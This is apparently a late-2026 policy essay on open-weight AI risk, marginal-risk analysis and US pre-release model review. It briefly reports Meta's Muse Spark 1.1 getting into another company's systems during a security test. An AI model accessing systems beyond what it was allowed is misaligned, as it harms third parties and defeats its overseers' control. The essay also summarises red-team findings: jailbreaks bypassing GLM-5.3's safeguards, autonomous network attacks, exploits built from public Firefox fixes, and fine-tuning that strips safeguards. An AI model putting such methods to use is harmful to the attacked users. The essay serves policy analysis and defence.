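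The Hugging Face investigation, in which an open model did work that closed ones refused, is some evidence for the signatories' position. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the older example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have for years found security holes on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them, yet they became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access than attackers to the systems being tested.

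Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes are painful. In the early days of internet attacks, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

Biology is Amodei's main counterexample. He worries that capable models will help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines. Vaccine makers have to test their product, manufacture it and get it to people, so they can't respond as fast as a software company, which can send a fix to millions of machines in a day.

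Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers also have slow physical work to do. They have to obtain materials and equipment, and they need practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make those steps harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI. Amodei's scenario assumes that most of these barriers are gone, and the history of software doesn't settle whether AI can remove them.

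Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, both open and closed, for cyber and biological risks and for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Whether this treats open and closed models equally depends on what the tests measure. Howard noted in 2023 that an open model identical to an approved closed one might still not offer the same guarantees, because anyone could fine-tune it. The two models would get the same result if officials tested only what a model can do, but the closed one might pass and the open one fail if officials also counted safeguards and monitoring. That outcome would benefit Anthropic, but it would also be correct if the open model really were more dangerous.

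### Building defences instead of restricting access

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to strengthen defence relative to attack by choosing which technologies to speed up. He set out the idea in a November 2023 essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means favouring inventions that protect people more than they help attackers. Bostrom favours this too, but Buterin wants to do it without giving a central authority more power. He rejects the freedom tag because central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that governments funded risky virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic.

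Buterin imagines a dangerous virus appearing in 2042. Air filters in buildings slow its spread, and cheap pocket testers detect it on people's breath. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are infected. That is enough to end the outbreak within two months, although a vaccine recipe is also available to any modern medical facility within weeks. People haven't built all this yet, but if they had, Amodei's comparison with Operation Warp Speed would be much less persuasive.

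The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to finish the defences. His first answer is legal liability, mainly for the users of AI. Owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe would also be liable, which would push them to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The same permit would cover every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt an army. Buterin is a critic of central control, and this plan involves a lot of it, but he prefers it to one country trying to dominate the rest.

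Kapoor and Narayanan propose less drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species or a superintelligence. To address catastrophic misuse, they favor resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous technology from spreading.

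In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation worked as well as it did for nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent barrier for AI, since developers know the main techniques and rivals can match the leaders within months. Hendrycks and colleagues would use chips as the barrier, but one discovery that made training much cheaper could make that barrier ineffective. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and keep tightening the rules as AI improved. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also expects a serious attempt at nonproliferation to be ineffective and damaging to freedom.

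Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of encryption as a warning. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed backdoors to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This history is good evidence that governments can exaggerate the danger of a useful technology. It is weaker evidence about biological risks because encryption, though it may hide a terrorist's messages, doesn't teach anyone to make a virus.

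The two camps partly agree. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to use any delay to strengthen infrastructure. They differ over how far governments should go to prolong that delay. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has a weakness because it requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, and the American government is bad at this.

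Howard cited an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 and wrote, "We have time." There now seems to be less time than he thought. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They still think people and organisations will adapt slowly, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right about all of this, defences could take a long time to catch up.

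### Concentrated power

Howard worried most about who would hold the full models. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is incapable of harm, any more than they can make a computer that can't be used for blackmail. Regulators who insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the public away from the weights and allow only a restricted service. The few people with full access would have an enormous advantage, which they could use to build even better models. Others would try to steal the weights or manoeuvre into positions at the companies and agencies that controlled them, and the board that issued licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

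The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar argument about Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos. It says the emphasis on restricting access concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies and leaves systems that attackers might target underprotected.

Publishing the weights doesn't spread power evenly, however. A company with 100,000 chips can run many copies of a downloaded model, while most individuals can't run even one copy of the largest models. Howard hoped that gamers might pool their graphics chips to train models of their own, but the leading open models still come from well-funded companies. Openness also spreads only what developers choose to publish. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret for its army and security services, and open releases elsewhere wouldn't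 give anyone else access to it.

Closed models don't automatically produce a monopoly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that there was frequent turnover among the leading models and their creators, and that no single model dominated every use. This competition limits what one company can do to its customers, but it offers less protection against a government that can give orders to all the companies.

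Buterin shares Howard's fear of concentrated power but thinks that spreading AI widely could also lead to it. Where attacking is easier than defending, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone may offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently. If open models made mass attacks easy, frightened voters might demand the surveillance that Howard wanted to prevent. The claim that openness protects freedom therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

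## How much danger does releasing a model's weights add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed looking at the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the extra risk of deliberate misuse they create beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. A person who uses an open-weight model to commit a crime might have managed it anyway with a search engine or an older model, so blaming the release for every such crime would exaggerate its danger.

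### How to assess marginal risk

The method has six steps. The analyst first describes the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. The analyst then establishes how much harm such attackers already do without open models, and what protects people from them. The next two steps are to look for evidence that open models increase that harm and to assess how easily new defences could offset the increase. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

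Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats and got opposite results. One was fake sexual images of people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and one automated service had produced more than 100,000. But open image models let users with no special skill make pictures of a particular person, and many of these models run on a laptop or phone. Websites can take the pictures down, but people also share them through private channels. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk.

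The other threat was the automated search for security holes in software. The authors judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and they knew of no criminals who had succeeded with an open model. They said this judgment depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools, and on more capable models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Models have become far more capable since then, so the 2024 judgment can't simply be applied to 2026.

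Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They pointed out that this didn't make the studies wrong, but it meant they hadn't shown that open models had increased the risk. Their own method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, but opponents of open release can use the same method.

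### An example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals try to break into hospital computer systems 200 times a year. With existing tools they succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the hospital $10 million. The expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $40 million a year. If a developer then releases a model that raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $60 million a year. The marginal risk is the $20 million difference. An analyst who blamed the model for every attack that involved it might report the full $60 million.

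In general, if N is the number of attempts per year, s the success rate and h the harm per success, the marginal risk is:

(N × s × h with the model) − (N × s × h without it)

A release can change all of these numbers. If the model makes attacks so cheap that criminals attempt 300 a year, the total rises to $90 million and the marginal risk to $50 million. If hospitals then use the same model to find and repair their weaknesses, and the success rate falls to 1.5%, the total is $45 million and the marginal risk is $5 million. If the success rate fell below about 1.3%, the release would reduce the harm.

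Most experiments measure only the success rate, because researchers can give people a task with and without a model and compare the results. They can't easily find out how many more people would attempt a crime. For a pandemic, estimates of all three numbers are little better than guesses.

### The moving baseline

The result also depends on which tools the analyst counts as already existing. Suppose five developers release one model each, one after another, and each model raises the hospital attackers' success rate by one percentage point, while the number of attempts stays at 200 a year.

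| | Success rate | Harm added since the previous release | Harm added since before all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 2% | – | – |
| Release 1 | 3% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Release 2 | 4% | $20 million | $40 million |
| Release 3 | 5% | $20 million | $60 million |
| Release 4 | 6% | $20 million | $80 million |
| Release 5 | 7% | $20 million | $100 million |

Together, the five models have raised the yearly harm from $40 million to $140 million, but no single assessment would have shown this increase. Each developer can correctly report that its model added one percentage point, and the fifth model looks especially harmless because it increases the harm by only a sixth.

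The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer that cannot influence the other four should compare its model with what attackers will have anyway. A government whose rules would cover all five should compare the world with the releases to the world without them. Most governments can stop some developers but not others, so their baseline falls somewhere in between. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would leave the field to Chinese models. If so, the ban would prevent only the harm that American releases add to the Chinese ones. But if every developer uses the first comparison, each can justify its release by pointing to the others, even if all of them would have accepted a common limit.

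Something similar happened with hacking skills in the summer of 2026. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 24% for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that was best at hacking in June, and 32% for Kimi K3 in July. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 54.4%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai obtained that score itself, so the comparison is rough, but GLM-5.3 scored about 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 had two months earlier, while Kimi K3 had scored only 8 points higher.

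### The NTIA report of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the concept of marginal risk in the 2024 study that President Biden's order commissioned. The study covered "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Despite its title, the NTIA chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares restricting open weights with monitoring their risks and with accepting or promoting openness.

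NTIA thought restrictions on releasing weights might make it harder for people to design biological weapons or for rival countries to build on American models. But it also thought restrictions would slow safety research, could drive developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. A restriction on large models would also not stop people from making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, which they were already doing with models well below the order's threshold of 10 billion weights. Some commenters on the study argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing weights.

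Monitoring would cost the government a lot of money and might force companies to disclose sensitive information, but officials would gain expertise and could target particular dangers. Leaving developers alone would burden them least, though the government would learn less about the risks.

NTIA found too little evidence that open weights added enough risk, compared with closed models and existing technology, to justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risk by collecting and evaluating evidence, and act if the danger grew, possibly by restricting some future models.

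This was a reasonable answer to the evidence of 2024, but because the baseline moves, an agency that compares each new model only with the last one may never see a change large enough to act on. It would need to set a level of total danger in advance and check new models against that. It would also have to act before a model's release, since later evidence of harm can only help officials decide about the next model.

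### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models indicates how much time defenders have to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before criminals get an equally good open model. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this gap for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

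AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. A full-length run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

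AISI didn't try hard to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But the simulated network, unlike a well-defended company, had no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it used only a few networks.

The estimate also followed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, made in April 2026 by the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would match them. After GLM-5.3 appeared, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, using a broader measure than CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws. On CyberGym itself, Z.ai reported 84.5%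 for GLM-5.3, slightly more than the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Evidence about general ability doesn't show the gap narrowing steadily either. *Beyond the Binary* recounts that in 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI now finds that it has averaged four months since January 2026. But Raschka calculated that Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. The lag also grows between releases because closed models keep improving, so its size depends on when it is measured.

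Releasing the weights of a model that trails the leaders can still add a lot of danger. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the best American models, they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which a criminal can't do. If Anthropic and OpenAI manage to block most attackers, the best hacking tool those attackers can get may be a weaker open model, and its release could help them more than a new closed model would.

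### Hacking with open models

By this measure, Kimi K3 was a modest step. It didn't manage a complete takeover on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the best American models averaged 20. In "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

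GLM-5.3 appears to be a bigger step. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it was good at building complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had been. In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude should be treated with some caution. CAISI independently assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's strongest result for any openly available model.

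The most concrete evidence comes from an experiment with web browsers. When Mozilla repairs a security hole in Firefox, it publishes the repair in its source code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack users during this gap. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that came out between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit the attacker's web page for the attack to read a file on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The same approach failed against Chrome, though the researchers spent around $100,000 on it.

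This comes close to measuring marginal risk, but Ament and colleagues didn't run a comparison group with older tools. They say that such attacks used to need a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a restricted frontier model, so few people could carry them out. The $1,000 also leaves out preparation, which brought their total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000. A criminal would have to pay for some of that preparation too, at least the first time. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

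An open model can now do work that recently required a skilled attacker or a restricted model, which undermines the assumptions behind the low rating that automated hacking received in 2024. Firefox and Chrome already send out updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities, observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

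### Experiments in biology

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models didn't significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Models have become far more capable since then, and according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab problems. But making a pathogen also requires physical work.

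Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that resembled steps in working with viruses. The researchers randomly chose who could use language models and who had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. That is about four people compared with five, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

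So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect on completion, but the results for individual tasks hint at one. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

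The models in the trial are also about a year and a half old. If open models trail closed ones by around half a year, the best open models passed that level early in 2026. The trial is therefore decent evidence that releasing a model of mid-2025 quality wouldn't have helped novices much in the laboratory, but it is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on biology problems done at a computer, where novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible if practical skill is the main obstacle, in which case better advice might help only up to a point.

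Neither experiment covers everything that people can do with open weights. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that no study had measured how much a model trained specifically on virology literature would help someone make a weapon. Anyone with the right data and enough computing power could try to build such a model from the weights of a general one.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them by modifying them. Wallace and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might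 have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it didn't advance the state of the art by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

Tests like this are much more informative than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and attackers may later find better training methods than the company had in 2025. Part of OpenAI's case was that other developers' open models were already nearly as capable. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the moving baseline for judging the next release.

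### What a developer can't undo

Publishing a model's weights by mistake can't be undone, but if a model is kept closed by mistake, people lose only what they would have done with it before its eventual release. If both errors are equally likely and equally harmful per month, waiting is better because it limits how long the error lasts. This justifies a delay while tests are running, but not keeping every model closed forever, since a long enough delay also does a lot of harm.

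According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security holes that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks of testing, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

The danger of a released model also changes over time. People may find better ways to use the same weights, so a test on release day can underestimate what the model will eventually do. But defences also improve, so a hacking model from 2026 should be less useful against updated software in 2028. For example, GLM-5.3 had relied on an additional, unpublished security hole in the latest versions of Firefox, which Mozilla closed on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it.

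Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the privacy of a downloaded model matters a great deal to criminals, who could direct teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that companies hosting open models for customers could do some monitoring, because they know which models they are running. But none of the hosts Ament and colleagues used, including Z.ai itself, interfered with the attacks on Firefox. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, though their actions otherwise looked like those of real attackers.

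Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Users who run an open model themselves can also get around its built-in safeguards, however well those safeguards resist trick questions, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. *Beyond the Binary* also cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning accidentally damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage.

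### Safeguards that survive modification

If developers could build safeguards that users can't remove, much of this problem would go away. One approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

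The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. That would be a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a well-funded group might overcome it by training for longer or using better data.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation, because many people now use models that search the web. Filtering protects best when the information is hard to find elsewhere, which is also when an unfiltered model would add the most risk. The largest open models also have several hundred times as many weights as the ones in the study, so they may be able to infer some of the missing facts.

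Filtering requires someone to decide which of billions of documents are dangerous, and mistakes are inevitable. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a project involving Anthropic, Shilov and colleagues instead trained small models so that knowledge of a chosen subject collected in a particular group of weights, which they could then delete. With imperfectly sorted data, this removed the subject with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. Relearning the subject took seven times as much training as it did after an older method of making models forget. Anthropic and AE Studio, an American technology company, followed in 2026 with research on modular training, which could let a developer keep dangerous knowledge in a separate module and leave that module out of the public weights.

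Both approaches suit biology better than hacking. A model can be an excellent general assistant without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but it's much harder to imagine one that writes and repairs software well and can't recognise a security hole, because the two skills overlap so heavily. The evidence of added danger is currently strongest for hacking, so these safeguards don't yet help much with the most pressing case.

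### Misuse, theft and copying of closed models

Supporters of open release often reply that closed models aren't safe either. Anthropic has documented criminals using Claude, a closed model, to break into computer systems. It has also documented what it called the first espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. Saxe cites both reports. In the study of novices working at a computer, about 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that closed release is safe, partly because developers can't reliably spot misuse.

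This reduces the marginal risk of open weights. If half of all attackers can already get what they want from a closed model, an equally capable open model can only help the other half. But Anthropic could describe those attacks because it had records of them, and it could close the attackers' accounts. The same attack run with an open model on the attacker's own computer may leave no record outside the victim's network. Comparing known cases will therefore make closed models look worse than they are.

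Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use them as freely as if they had been released. But a spy agency that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret, whereas an open release makes it available to every criminal at once. The possibility of theft is therefore a stronger reason to think that release adds little danger from hostile governments than to think the same of the small groups that Bostrom worried about.

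The best version of the reply is probably that rivals can copy a closed model through distillation, since this may already be happening. The Decoder reported an American accusation that Moonshot had distilled one of Anthropic's models, and suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other things. If so, rivals can copy many of a closed model's abilities within months, but not all of them equally well. The delay from keeping weights secret can still be useful. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software, which let them start repairs before attackers had GLM-5.3.

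## Government testing before release

Officials can find out how dangerous a model is after its developer has published the weights, but they can do little about it by then. Several governments therefore want to examine the most capable models before release. The mildest rules only require developers to tell the government what they are training and how their own tests went. Stricter rules let officials test the model or appoint someone else to do it, and the strictest forbid release without government approval.

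Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the government, explain how they protected the model's weights, and hand over their safety test results. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, told senior officials to end all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced models.

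### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign his own AI order on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, attributes this to objections from David Sacks. Trump signed a slightly different version in private on 2 June, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking, and a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a covered frontier model.

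Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. The partners try the model after those 30 days, so the public may have to wait much longer than a month.

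The rest of the order explains why the government wants access to models before their release. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also calls for a new clearinghouse to coordinate the search for security holes and the distribution of fixes. If this works, defenders will have fixed some of the holes a model can find before criminals can use the model.

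According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the draft that Trump rejected in May would have allowed 90 days of access, while some people in the industry had wanted 14. BGR found only one other notable difference: officials would consult the standards agency through the commerce secretary instead of directly. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who used to work for Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry but said companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

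The order has two large gaps. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that is excellent at virology but poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered model. The order also doesn't specify what officials should do if the test results alarm them.

One clause, meant to reassure developers, provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But it doesn't limit what officials can do under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

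### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework in early August, but the administration has kept it secret. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders have to infer how it works from the order and from how officials have treated particular models.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, announced on 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic and before the framework was complete. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and officials asked the company to start with a small group of partners whose names it had given them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved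 a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. It infers from the timing that OpenAI had learned from what happened to Anthropic. The inference is plausible, though OpenAI may also have thought the request reasonable. Either way, a company would find it hard to refuse a government that had just shut down a competitor's best product.

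Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks American agencies worry about most. Publishing the review procedure, including how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it, would create neither risk.

ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September (ARI 2026). The 28 organisations that signed it ranged from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that normally opposes regulation. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies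 would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

### Whether the framework covers open-weight models

The reports agree that American open-weight models are exempt but disagree about Chinese ones, and only the text of the framework could settle the question. Hess mentioned an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the exclusion seems to cover Chinese models as well.

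Whether an exemption from review covers Chinese models as well as American ones makes little practical difference for now. The framework depends on developers volunteering their models, and Moonshot or Z.ai would have little reason to give the NSA a month's access to an unreleased one. CAISI can test Chinese open models without their developers' help once the weights are public, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The exemption's scope would matter if Congress made the review a condition of selling in the United States, because exempting only American models would then favour domestic companies.

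MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to review all of them. He uses Meta as an example. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The reported exemption would excuse version 1.2 from review because Meta plans to publish its weights, even though publishing makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer could even publish a model's weights to avoid review.

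The main objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness, since rivals can distill them and customers can fine-tune them. This reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both, and distillation usually produces a weaker model. A better answer is to test what an open model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it.

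If a model fails the review, the government must be able to keep people from using it. Critics say that is impossible once the weights are on the internet. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He points out that most people get models from Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which must all obey American law. A ban would therefore reduce the number of people with a dangerous model, which is useful if the risk grows with each additional person who has it. But it wouldn't stop a criminal who had already downloaded a copy, so a test before publication is much more useful than a ban afterwards.

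### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and supervision by their boards. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

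The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is responsible for carrying out this testing. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it held its first official meeting on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems early. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

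The accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board check its compliance. The controls should, among other things, ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

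Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that these pledges are also voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December and release its next model before the auditor had examined anything. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but the law specifies what those accountants must check and punishes them for negligence. AI auditors have no comparable rules. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

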